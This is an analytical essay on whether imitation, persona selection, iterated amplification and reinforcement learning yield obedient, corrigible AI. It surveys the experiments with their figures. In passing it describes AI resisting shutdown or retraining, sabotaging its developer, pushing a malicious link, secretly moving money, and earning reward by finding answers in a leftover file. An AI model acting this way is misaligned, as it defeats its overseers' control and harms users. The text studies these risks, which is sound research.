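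The word "deliberately" is important here, because an imitator can still do something by mistake that its demonstrator would not do. A single mistake can also put it in a situation no demonstrator faced, where its next prediction is less reliable. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed to deal with this. It keeps several plausible models of the demonstrator and takes each action with the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. With the remaining probability, it asks the demonstrator what to do. If one model gives two actions probabilities of 70% and 30%, and another gives them 60% and 40%, the imitator takes the first action 60% of the time and the second 30% of the time, and asks the remaining 10% of the time.

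Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability with the imitator acting instead has an upper limit. The imitator's requests for help also quickly become rare. This is close to a mathematical version of Christiano's claim, but a deployed language model usually has no demonstrator to ask. Developers of reward-trained models similarly use the KL penalty to keep the model near a trusted predictor, although Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that this is unreliable. The theorem also limits only events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting, so it does not cover harmful acts that people commit often.

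### People often disobey

People lie to their employers, hide mistakes, resist dismissal and try to gain power over one another. Human writing contains many examples of this behavior and of how people excuse it. A model that faithfully imitated an office worker who had just learned they were being replaced might help with the handover, but it might also argue, stall or copy the client list, because some people would do each of these things.

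A model that imitates people faithfully is therefore unlikely to do something no human would think of doing, but there is less reason to expect it to obey. It would disobey about as often as people in the same situation, as far as its training text reflects their behavior.

Lowering the temperature changes the proportions, as it does with errors in chess, but not always for the better. If one person in a thousand would sabotage the company's records when fired, a low temperature practically removes the sabotage. But if 60% of people would lie about a mistake to keep their job, a model that had learned this proportion and could only lie or tell the truth would lie almost every time at a low temperature.

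The case that imitation makes a model corrigible is weaker still. People may accept a reprimand or even dismissal, but few would let an employer rewrite their motives, and most would think it right to refuse. A model that copied human attitudes to such a request would copy the refusal. Institutions limit human disobedience through wages, contracts and courts, which give people reasons to comply. A model does not share those reasons, though it may imitate the compliance they produced.

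### From one person to many fast copies

The argument compares a model with a person, but developers run very many copies of a successful model at once. An imitator can therefore match its demonstrators' rate of misconduct exactly and still produce far more misconduct than any of them. Suppose the chance of a seriously harmful act is one in a million per conversation, which would be an excellent record for a human employee. The chance of at least one such act is about 63% over a million independent conversations and nearly 100% over ten million.

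Copies of a model are also more alike than people are. A dishonest bank clerk has to get past an auditor who may be honest, but if both are copies of the same model, the circumstances that lead one to cheat may also affect the other. Speed removes another safeguard, because a person who plans a fraud over several months has time to reconsider and colleagues have time to notice, while a fast system could do the same work in an afternoon.

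No human demonstrator has ever been a million copies of one mind, so the model has no record of what a human would do in that position and has to extrapolate. It could extrapolate from how honest organisations behave, which human text describes at length, but imitation does not guarantee that it will extrapolate from them rather than from a conspiracy or an army.

### Where a model's character comes from

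Ordinary human conduct is not obedient enough, so a model's obedience depends on which character fine-tuning selects. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), from Anthropic, which develops the Claude assistants, gives the fullest statement of this idea. In their account, a model learns during text prediction to simulate many characters, or personas, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Later training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished product behaves.

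The theory predicts that training a model on a response to a request will make the Assistant more like the sort of character who would respond that way. Researchers found that a model trained to write insecure code for simple programming tasks also began to express desires to harm humans. This is puzzling if training only teaches a way of writing code, but less so if the insecure code suggests that the Assistant is malicious. When the researchers changed the requests to ask explicitly for insecure code, training on the same code no longer had this broad effect, since writing it was now a way of being helpful.

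Measurements of models' internal activity also support the theory. Marks and colleagues describe a pattern of activity in OpenAI's GPT-4o that grows stronger when narrow training of this kind makes the model misbehave more generally. The pattern also responds to quotations from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another study they review found a direction in models' internal activity that separates the Assistant from other characters. This direction existed before fine-tuning and seemed to represent helpful, professional humans.

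Two other papers find similar continuity. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines persona vectors, directions in a model's activity that strengthen or weaken a trait when researchers add them. Vectors taken from early in the pretraining of OLMo-3, an openly documented model, still changed its behaviour after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that simple detectors could read emotional content from base models as well as from their fine-tuned versions.

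These results are good evidence that fine-tuning reuses what a model learned from prediction, but weaker evidence that it produces obedience. A model needs some internal representation of deceit whether it deceives people or only recognises deceit in a novel. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* describes later training as adjusting the strength of a persona, and obedience depends on that adjustment. Marks and colleagues add that patterns carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers would overestimate how common they are.

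In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of whether pretraining text affects a model's later conduct. They trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 500 billion tokens of web text followed by 50 billion tokens of more selected material, and varied only the discussion of AI in the text. They trained one model on ordinary text and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AI systems behaved well in one model's documents and badly in the other's.

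Tice and colleagues then gave the models short scenarios, each with a choice between an acceptable action and a misaligned one that would help an AI keep its goals, gain resources or avoid shutdown. They drew 2,671 scenarios from articles and similar sources, and the synthetic documents depicted situations like these. Another 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any fine-tuning.

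| Pretraining text | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Added documents about badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| Added documents about well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even on scenarios the documents did not cover. The bad examples had a small effect, and only on scenarios the documents covered. Guessing between the two options in each question would score 50%, so the model trained on ordinary text had only a slight overall preference for the acceptable action. The model was small and may have misunderstood some questions, but its score gives little support to the idea that imitating internet text makes a model well behaved.

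All four models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and DPO. With a prompt asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model pretrained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model pretrained on ordinary text. So light fine-tuning did not erase the influence of pretraining. But the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI also did better after fine-tuning than the one pretrained only on ordinary text, which does not fit the idea that models simply imitate their training text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to target.

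The fine-tuning data had little to do with the risks in the scenarios, since its safety examples mostly concerned users who ask for dangerous or toxic material. More relevant data might have closed some of the gap. Tice and colleagues could not afford to repeat the training runs with different random starting points, and they did not test reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked, which leading developers now use heavily.

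The experiment supports the view that character comes partly from imitation, but its most useful demonstrators were imaginary AI systems. Marks and colleagues recommend adding such examples to training data for the same reason. They point out that fiction rarely shows characters who are comfortable with being switched off or modified, or who can coordinate with many copies of themselves. Corrigibility and large-scale use require these traits, so developers may have to write the demonstrations themselves.

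Without such demonstrations, a more human character can be less corrigible. Marks and colleagues expect that an Assistant that objects to harmful requests will also object to being retrained to comply with them. They also think a model might portray the Assistant as resentful of its treatment, which could lead it to sabotage its developer's work. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) raises the related worry that an Assistant assembled from fragments of many speakers during later training may value things nobody intended.

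### Compliant words and compliant systems

Marks and colleagues are unsure whether the Assistant accounts for everything a model does, or whether the model might have aims of its own and merely play the Assistant. Zack Davis, a writer on AI alignment, wrote a dialogue about much the same dispute in 2023. Simplicia, the optimist, tells GPT-4 that she needs to shut it down to adjust its goals, and it agrees. Doomimir, the pessimist, calls this role-play. He argues that a captive alien actress could learn to play an obedient character perfectly, and that the director couldn't learn from the script whether she planned to rebel after the show.

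Simplicia answers that one could connect the model's output to a command line and let it actually switch itself off. She also thinks the model does useful work by following the reasoning steps that people would use, so its abilities and good conduct come from the same source. When the imitation breaks down, as when a base model gets stuck repeating a phrase, the model produces useless output rather than competently pursuing some other goal. In the comments under *The standard analogy*, a later dialogue in the series, a critic complained that Simplicia never seems to have an argument for why progress towards human-like behaviour should reassure Doomimir.

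One commenter on the 2023 dialogue objected that the actress analogy assumes the model contains a separate agent with its own goals. The commenter argued that models had become much more capable between GPT-2 and GPT-4 without any sign of such an agent, and that the extra intelligence seemed to go directly into prediction. Cohen and Hutter's arguments give some reason to expect a pure imitator to develop this way. The absence of visible signs is weaker evidence, since a competent actress would not show any.

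A second commenter raised an objection that does not depend on an actress. The user in Davis's example only types a sentence about shutdown, without trying to shut anything down, and the model types a reply. Even an honest predictor might reply "of course" because assistants in dialogues say such things, and then act differently when it controls a machine. The scenarios that Tice and colleagues used have the same limitation, because the model only chooses between two descriptions of an action and does not act.

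The commenters also suggested ways to test this. One was to give a model a working set of software tools, including a function described as ending its process and permanently deleting its parameters, then tell it to shut itself down and see whether it calls the function. Another was to measure how well a model's statements about what it would do match what it does across many situations. The commenter who had raised the objection proposed pausing a system that makes and carries out its own plans, inserting a report that the user is trying to switch it off, and seeing whether its next plan allows this. That commenter expected the system to pass and thought this would be real evidence that the system was somewhat corrigible, but that the result might not carry over to language models used in other ways.

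## Iterated amplification, step by step

Iterated amplification tries to build a better demonstrator for a model to imitate, so that the model can become more capable than any existing demonstrator. A person works on a question with several copies of the model, and the model learns to imitate what this team produces. The person then works with copies of the improved model. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes the scheme in technical detail and reports tests on small problems.

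Iterated amplification was designed for tasks such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network. No single person can do such work well, or understand enough of it to judge someone else's attempt. Developers could wait and judge the results, but an economic policy may take years to show its effects. They therefore tend to use something easier to measure, such as how satisfied users say they are, and a system trained hard on that measure may learn to manipulate the users.

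### The human, the model and the team

Christiano and colleagues call the human expert H and the model X, and write Amplifyᴴ(X) for the team of H and several copies of X. In the amplification step, H receives a question, thinks of a subquestion that would help, sends it to a copy of X and reads the answer. After a fixed number of subquestions, H writes a final answer. In the distillation step, X learns by ordinary supervised training to give the team's answer without any subquestions.

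The team does not have to be efficient. If ten copies working together do only 10% better than one, X can still learn from them. The copies can work one after another, and H doesn't have to manage rivalries among them as the head of a human team would.

H is slow and expensive, however, so the researchers add a second model, H′, which learns to predict H's choices. H′ only has to learn how to pick subquestions and combine the answers, which should take far fewer examples than learning to answer the questions outright. Four processes then run at the same time:

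1. H answers questions with the help of X, while the software records each subquestion, each reply from X and H's final answer.
2. H′ learns from these records to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers further questions with the help of X.
4. X learns to predict the answers that H′ and X produced together.

The answers X must learn to imitate therefore keep changing. Whenever X improves, the team gets better replies to its subquestions and gives better final answers. H′ has to keep learning too, because H's choices depend on X's changing replies. To make the team's answers more stable, the researchers built the team from an average of X's recent versions instead of the newest one.

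At the start, X answers at random, so H gets no useful help and can answer only the questions H could answer alone. X therefore first learns simply to imitate H.

### One question through two rounds

One of the test tasks is like a game with 64 numbered lockers, each containing a card with a locker's number on it. No number appears on two cards. The question is where someone ends up if they start at locker 5 and follow the cards four times. X sees all the cards at once, while H can look at only one at a time but knows that four steps are two steps followed by another two.

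In the first round X is no help, but H can answer two-step questions alone. The card in locker 5 says 17 and the card in locker 17 says 42, so two steps from 5 lead to 42. After many questions like this, with different cards each time, X can answer two-step questions directly.

In the second round, H gets the four-step question. H asks a copy of X where two steps from 5 lead, and the copy answers 42. H then asks where two steps from 42 lead, gets 8, and gives that as the final answer. This took H no more effort than the two-step question did, but X now has four-step answers to learn from. In the next round, the team can answer eight-step questions. With one extra card for odd numbers, five rounds are enough for any number of steps up to 63.

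In the actual training, the four processes overlapped, and errors passed from one level to the next. If X follows two steps correctly 95% of the time, a team that needs two such answers in a row will be right about 90% of the time, and X will do slightly worse than the team it imitates. Christiano and colleagues observed both the team's compounding errors and X's imperfect imitation, but X still learned the longer chains. This was probably because X became almost perfect on short chains while it was still learning longer ones, and because scattered mistakes in the team's answers partly cancel out in training, as they did for the model that learned chess from weak players.

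### What X imitates

X is still an imitator, because it learns only to reproduce answers and gets no reward for results. But it imitates a team made up of a human leader and copies of X. A reader of *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, an overview of the scheme, calculated how large a group X ends up imitating. Suppose X contributes nothing at first, and each team consists of one human and two copies of X. After one round X imitates one human. After two rounds it imitates a human with two human helpers, and after n rounds it imitates a group of 2ⁿ − 1 humans. Ten rounds give 1,023 people, and thirty give more than a billion.

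Christiano calls the ideal limit of this process HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and defined it in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018). In the definition, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Nobody could build this, but Christiano wanted it as a definition and thought it was the best precise account he had of a person's "enlightened judgment".

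Readers asked how such a chain could ever produce an answer. If Hugh passes every question on, no copy in the infinite chain ever answers it. One commenter replied that Hugh can answer easy questions himself and split up the others. If he is asked to prove a conjecture, he might say that he could do it given three smaller results, and ask copies of himself to prove each one. Those copies split their tasks again, until each piece is easy enough for a copy to prove directly.

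The definition also allows bad solutions. One reader imagined an answer so persuasive that any Hugh who read it would give the same answer himself. The levels of the tower would then be consistent with one another but all wrong. Christiano agreed there could be several solutions, and said he would not count on a method finding the good one without further work.

A buildable version replaces the perfect copies with a predictor's guess at what a human would say after consulting the same predictor. Christiano noted that this system cannot be more capable than the predictor itself, and suspected it would be less so. That limit depends on what the network and its training procedure can learn from the best possible data, not on the ability of human writers, so a bigger network can raise it. For example, a network too small for the locker game would not learn it from any team.

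Iterated amplification can also train X without imitation. Christiano and colleagues suspected that in many important applications, developers would instead train X to maximise a reward based on the team's judgements. The reader who counted the humans thought the imitating version was safe and the reward-maximising version was unsafe, and suggested giving them different names.

### Five small tasks

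Christiano and colleagues tested the scheme on four tasks besides the locker game. One was to find the value of a variable in a series of 64 definitions that refer to one another. Another was to add up a function's values over all inputs that match a pattern. The other two, on networks of 64 points, were to find the distance between two points and to find the root of the tree that contains a given point. Training began with small versions of each task, and the researchers increased the size whenever X predicted its training answers with at least 85% accuracy.

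They compared the model trained by iterated amplification with one that learned directly from correct answers. The amplification model learned all five tasks, some a little more slowly. It also needed about twice as much computation per question, because producing one training answer meant running both H′ and X between three and ten times.

The advantage of iterated amplification was that the expert had to supply only what the researchers describe as tens of thousands of examples of how to split up a question, whereas direct training needed tens of millions of correct answers. By their count, requests to H ranged from 6,000 for the variable task to 24,000 for the distance task. Few developers could pay experts for tens of millions of answers, and for the tasks that motivated the scheme, no expert knows the answers.

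H could solve the four-step locker problem alone by opening four lockers, so why couldn't X just watch H for longer? One participant in an online discussion of the scheme answered that the issue is cost. A developer can collect more answers of the same quality, or get better answers by giving the human more help, and alternating between the two should be cheaper than only collecting more answers.

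The experiments were much easier than the method's intended use, mainly because H was a short program with a fixed rule for splitting up each kind of question. Unlike a person, it could not get tired, misread an answer or choose an unhelpful subquestion. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether people can split up interesting real problems. A computer could also check the answers to all the questions, which made the experiments easier to run but meant that nobody needed the method to find those answers. The training questions had to include every kind of subquestion that H might ask. This was easy to arrange for five known rules, but the designers of a real system would have to work out what those subquestions were.

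X was faster than H. A computer that simply follows H's rules solves all five tasks inefficiently, whereas X learned to answer directly. But the rules already determined the right answer to every question, so someone who applied them for long enough would have found anything X discovered.

### Why repetition matters

dxu's comparison of scaffolding with drawing many answers and keeping the best is a reasonable rough picture of a model that never changes. On a bell curve, the best of 10 answers gains about 1.5 standard deviations, and each further tenfold increase in work adds less.

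Suppose developers train the model on its best-of-10 answers until its average answer is as good as those were, then repeat the process. If each new model's answers vary as widely as the original model's, each round adds about 1.5 standard deviations, and ten rounds add about 15. The ten rounds take 100 draws per question in total. Finding an answer that good by drawing from the original model would take about 10⁵⁰ draws.

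The result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that the answers keep their original spread. A model that exactly reproduced the winners would give less varied answers than the original model, because the winners are closer to one another in quality. The best of ten such winners is equivalent to the best of 100 original answers, so ten rounds would be equivalent to the best of ten billion, or about 6.4 standard deviations. Distillation would still make an otherwise impossible search practical, but the gains would shrink with each round, much as dxu described. They can avoid shrinking only if each round makes possible some answers that were out of reach before. The locker game met this condition because a model that could take two steps at once put four steps within the team's reach.

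The other assumption is that someone can always tell which answer is best, though the judge doesn't have to be perfect. If the correlation between the judge's scores and the real quality is 0.7, each round adds about 1.1 standard deviations, and ten rounds still add about 11. But a judge who understood the answers in the first round may not understand those in the tenth. If the correlation starts at 1 and halves every round, the total gain never exceeds about 3.1 standard deviations. Picking the best of 10,000 answers in a single round would gain more, about 3.9.

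In the version of iterated amplification that Christiano and colleagues tested, H's work takes the place of selecting winners. If H asks unhelpful subquestions or combines the replies badly, the team will be no better than X, and X will have nothing to learn from it.

dxu left room for this kind of improvement, accepting that a change in the distribution of the model's answers could close a gap that scaffolding cannot. The changes dxu considered, step-by-step reasoning and filling the prompt with relevant research, each work only once, whereas distillation can change the distribution repeatedly. dxu's claim is therefore persuasive about scaffolding around a fixed model, but it doesn't show that a model trained again and again on its own amplified answers will stay close to where it began.

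dxu's point about forming hypotheses and interpreting results does apply to iterated amplification. dxu thought that both depend on a researcher's taste, which published papers seldom describe. If a team of copies cannot do this work either, the next model will not learn it from them.

### Can people split up hard problems?

Factored cognition is the idea that people can break difficult thinking into small, fairly separate pieces. Iterated amplification needs a large enough team of non-experts, each seeing a small part of a problem, to match and eventually surpass an expert. This goes beyond what organisations already show, which is that a team of experts can outperform one expert. One participant in an online discussion gave the example of a business owner who cannot write a good contract. The hope is that an enormous number of copies of the owner could together write one as well as someone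 who knows the law.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of choosing between two designs for a public transit system. H could ask how useful each design is, what it would cost and what might go wrong. The question about cost leads to smaller ones, such as which existing projects are comparable and how much disruption construction would cause. H then has to weigh costs today against costs in twenty years, and Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn such value judgements along with the facts. The example is plausible because comparing two designs consists largely of separate considerations. Coming up with a third design that is better than both may be harder to divide into smaller questions.

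A reader of Christiano's post on HCH asked for the hardest problem that a limited version could solve. This version has ten levels of people, and each person has one day and can ask ten subquestions. That adds up to about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that this version could roughly get from no knowledge of calculus to general relativity, depending on the person, but said most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus.

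Ought, a non-profit that worked on factored cognition, tried a related arrangement with real people. In its relay experiments, each participant worked briefly on a programming or maths problem, then left notes for the next person. The experiments were useful tests of whether people can hand over half-finished work. But participants used concepts they already knew, so even complete success would not show that a relay can invent new ones.

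A thought experiment from a later debate about language models concerns this problem. Imagine competent adults who lived a century before linear algebra existed. Each works for one hour, leaves notes for the others and is then fired. Together they must invent the whole subject, including matrices, determinants, eigenvectors and dozens of other concepts that depend on one another. The sceptic who proposed this thought they would fail however many of them there were and however good their notes, because a newcomer needs far more than an hour to learn the existing concepts well enough to add to them. The other participant was less sure, and thought that obsessive note-taking and better ways of using notes might be enough.

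The sceptic's argument is convincing about people who start from nothing each hour, and therefore about HCH with short working times. It is weaker against iterated amplification because X retains what earlier teams worked out through training, so a later copy of X can begin its hour already fluent in determinants. H still works only an hour at a time, and by the tenth round may be choosing subquestions and combining answers in a subject that H has never had time to learn. Christiano and colleagues expected that H could eventually delegate the choice of subquestions to X as well. That would solve the fluency problem, but humans would direct less of the work.

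### Experiments with delegation

An early success came in 2021, when Wu and colleagues had a model summarise books. The model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had an account of the whole book. Stories are a favourable case for this method because most passages make some sense on their own.

EleutherAI, an open research group, tested GPT-3 on nested arithmetic expressions. On the simplest of these, GPT-3 got 66% right when it worked step by step and 15% when it answered directly. With three levels of nesting, it got 17% right step by step and less than 2% directly. Working step by step helped at every level, but one wrong step could make the final answer wrong. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete twenty steps without error only 36% of the time. Later models make fewer such mistakes, but their errors still accumulate in the same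 way on longer tasks.

More recent experiments include people. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions it was unsure about. The model divided each question into subtasks, completed those it was confident about and left the others to people recruited online. It then combined the results into a final answer.

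This helped with factual questions that required several searches. People working alone got 45% of them right, the model alone 30%, and the two together 55%. On questions about long stories, delegation raised people's accuracy from 37.5% to 62.5%, but the model alone did equally well, and people had received almost none of the subtasks. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 8% (one question out of twelve). Many of these questions required several pieces of expert knowledge at once, which the participants lacked.

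With delegation, people got no questions right on three tests of whether an AI system was behaving deceptively. Working alone, they had got about 57%, 17% and 100% right. Each test included only a handful of questions, so the exact percentages mean little, but Xu and colleagues could see what went wrong. In one conversation, an AI tutor gave gardening advice while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks about weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away, and none was about whether the tutor was acting suspiciously. In another case, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. The model produced fourteen subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, and answered them all itself with high confidence.

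In iterated amplification, a human chooses the subquestions, at least at first, and a person looking for deceit would probably have asked about it. The failure is therefore more relevant to the later stages, when H′ or X chooses the subquestions. It also shows how splitting up a question can hide what matters. A copy of X given only the subtask about cats could answer it perfectly and honestly, and the team would still miss the fraud.

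Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried to fix this fault. They required a Gemini model to state the overall objective first and explain how each subtask contributed to it, and they let it divide unresolved subtasks further. At least three people answered each of the 3,957 questions, and accuracy was 62.5% without help and 64.5% with delegation.

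People were slightly more accurate overall with delegation, but on questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, their accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with delegation. On questions that Gemini got right, their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points. Shi and colleagues caution that these comparisons do not prove that delegation caused the changes. But on one of the test sets, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers and may well have accepted many of its mistakes.

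This matters for iterated amplification because H is supposed to make the team better than X. If people working with a model tend to repeat its mistakes, the next model will learn those mistakes from the team, and further rounds will not remove them. The helpers in these experiments were ordinary participants with little training. Experts might correct more errors, but no one is an expert in work beyond any human's ability.

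### Models that call themselves

Some systems leave the person out and let a model delegate to further runs of itself. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) formally defines one. The model can write a special marker followed by a subquestion, which pauses its current text and starts a new run. The new run receives only the subquestion and can start further runs. When it finishes, only its answer goes back into the paused text. This resembles HCH with a model in Hugh's place. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) uses the same design to study how models learn to delegate.

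In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) applied a related idea to texts too long or too dense for a model to handle in one reading. Their system stores the text in a programming environment, where the model writes code that splits it up and sends the pieces to other model runs. A loop in that code can make thousands of these calls. The hardest test required comparing nearly every pair of entries in a 32,000-token text. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.1 out of 100 on its own, 58 when it could delegate to the smaller GPT-5-mini, and 76 when the delegated runs could delegate in turn, down to a third level.

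That is a large gain for a model whose parameters did not change, and larger than the comparison with best-of-many sampling would suggest. But much of it came from code, since GPT-5 scored 44 when it could write programs but not delegate. The test also required a huge number of easy comparisons and no difficult idea. Delegation of this kind lets a model do more work reliably, which is useful in research but different from forming a promising hypothesis.

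More delegation did not always help. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 23 on the same test with one level of delegation and 21 with three. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab found that this model often made errors in its code, and each further level gave it more chances to make them. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), an attempt to reproduce their results, also found that deeper delegation reduced accuracy and slowed the models down. In one run, DeepSeek v3.2 spent over twelve minutes writing out the details of its subquestions and never gave the answer in the required form.

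Results also depended heavily on who decided how to split up a problem. On a set of long reasoning problems, GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, scored 39% overall as a single model and 51% with delegation. But delegation lowered its scores in two of the five subjects, from 26% to 6% in mathematics and from 40% to 11% in computer science. When the researchers added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 66%, with 32% in mathematics and 46% in computer science. By adding the hints, they supplied part of what H contributes in the 2018 paper.

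Zhang, Kraska and Khattab also tried distillation. They recorded runs in which Qwen3-Coder led the work and a much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, answered the subquestions. Training the small model on 1,000 of the better runs improved its results as a leader by a median of 28% across four kinds of task, even though the training problems came from a different set. The small model learned from a larger one how to lead, much as H′ learns from H, but they stopped after one round. To test iterated amplification, they would need to have the improved model work with copies of itself, train it on the team's output, and see whether the gains continued.

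## Reinforcement learning on outcomes

To make models reason better, developers mostly used outcome-based reinforcement learning rather than iterated amplification. OpenAI trained its o1 models with large-scale reinforcement learning to reason step by step before answering, according to its *o1 System Card* (2024). This kind of training doesn't require anyone to demonstrate the reasoning or divide the problem into parts.

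### One update

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe the procedure that the Chinese company DeepSeek used. The model first writes several answers to the same problem. A checker then compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the model's program against a set of tests, and gives a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The training software turns each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better the answer did than the rest of its group:

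advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer has −0.58. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answer and lowers that of the tokens in the wrong ones, in proportion to the advantages. If three of the four were right, each right answer would get 0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so a rare success or a rare failure has the largest effect. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

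DeepSeek used 16 answers per problem and 32 problems per step. It also limited how much one update could change an answer's probability and added a small KL penalty.

Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including those in a mistaken step that came before a correct result. Over many samples, training makes such steps less likely only if they are more common in failed answers than in successful ones. Very hard problems are a bigger difficulty. If the model solves a problem 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 answers will contain a correct one, but if it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, only about one group in 600 will.

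### Search, and the two Go programs

Expert iteration is an older method that comes closer to iterated amplification. A program searches for a better move than the one its network would choose without searching, then trains the network to choose that move immediately. The next search uses the improved network and finds even better moves. The search corresponds to the team of copies in iterated amplification, and the training is distillation.

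Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its developers first trained a network to predict the moves of strong human players, then improved it through games against itself. AlphaGo Zero, which followed a year later, used no human games. It started with random moves and learned from its own searches and from who won each game. After three days of training, it won 100 games to none against the version that had beaten Lee. So human games helped AlphaGo get started, but a program could become superhuman at Go without them.

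Language models, like AlphaGo but unlike AlphaGo Zero, learn to imitate humans before they learn from rewards. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that there are far too many possible outputs in language for a model to find rewards by starting at random. A Go player has at most 361 places to put a stone, whereas a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at every position, and almost all sequences of tokens are nonsense. Imitation makes the model's attempts sensible enough for some to succeed. Yue and colleagues think it may also confine the model to outputs close to human text, because anything further away is likely to be nonsense and earn no reward.

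In iterated amplification, the model learns to give whatever answer the human expert H would put together, good or bad. In expert iteration and outcome-based reinforcement learning, a checker determines what counts as success, so the model can correct errors that every human makes. But it can also earn full reward by a method that no human would accept, such as finding the answer in a file left on the computer.

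### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek's January 2025 experiment made the method widely known. Guo and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a base model, DeepSeek-V3 Base, without first fine-tuning it on human demonstrations, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model would try. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format.

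The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) during training. Taking the most common of several answers raised this to 86.7%. The model's answers also became much longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternatives. At one point in training, it began to use the word "wait" much more often when reconsidering a step.

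R1-Zero showed that a checker and a good base model were enough to produce long, effective reasoning that nobody had written out for the model to copy. Its AIME result is not evidence of superhuman mathematics, because the AIME is a competition for high-school students and the human scores it surpassed were averages. Later models have moved on to much harder problems.

R1-Zero's output was unpleasant to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in one answer. For the finished product, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added demonstrations of more readable reasoning, further fine-tuning and rewards based on human preferences. The first batch of demonstrations lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, but later stages raised it to 79.8%. An earlier report on the same model, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), puts OpenAI's o1 at 79.2%. The additional training also made the model much better at following instructions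 about the form of its answers. On one test, it followed them 83.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for R1-Zero.

Other groups soon repeated the method with smaller models, whose training they could study closely. These studies started a dispute about what the models had learned from the rewards.

### Measuring what a model can reach

A model that goes from 15.6% to 77.9% may have learned to solve new problems. It may also have learned to solve reliably what it could already solve now and then. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

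pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A problem that the model solves in 1% of attempts has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of about 92%. A problem with p = 0 stays unsolved however often the model tries. To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n answers, at least as many as k, and count the c correct ones. They then calculate the chance that k answers picked from those n include a correct one:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

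Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@5 is 1 − 56/252, or about 78%.

If reinforcement learning only improves reliability, the base model should catch up with the trained one when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues found that it did. The trained models were better with one attempt, but the base models usually overtook them with a hundred or more. The study compared Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. It also tested programming and problems that included pictures. On a set of mathematics and science questions called Minerva, the largest base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 attempts.

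In one of their own training runs, they followed a 7-billion-parameter model and tested it on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on:

| Training steps | Solved on the first attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The gain in reliability is large, but the loss of about 43 problems at the bottom of the last column is too big to dismiss as noise. Training doesn't always cause this loss. In shorter runs on the same problems, models trained with three of six algorithms did as well as the untrained model at 256 attempts, or very slightly better.

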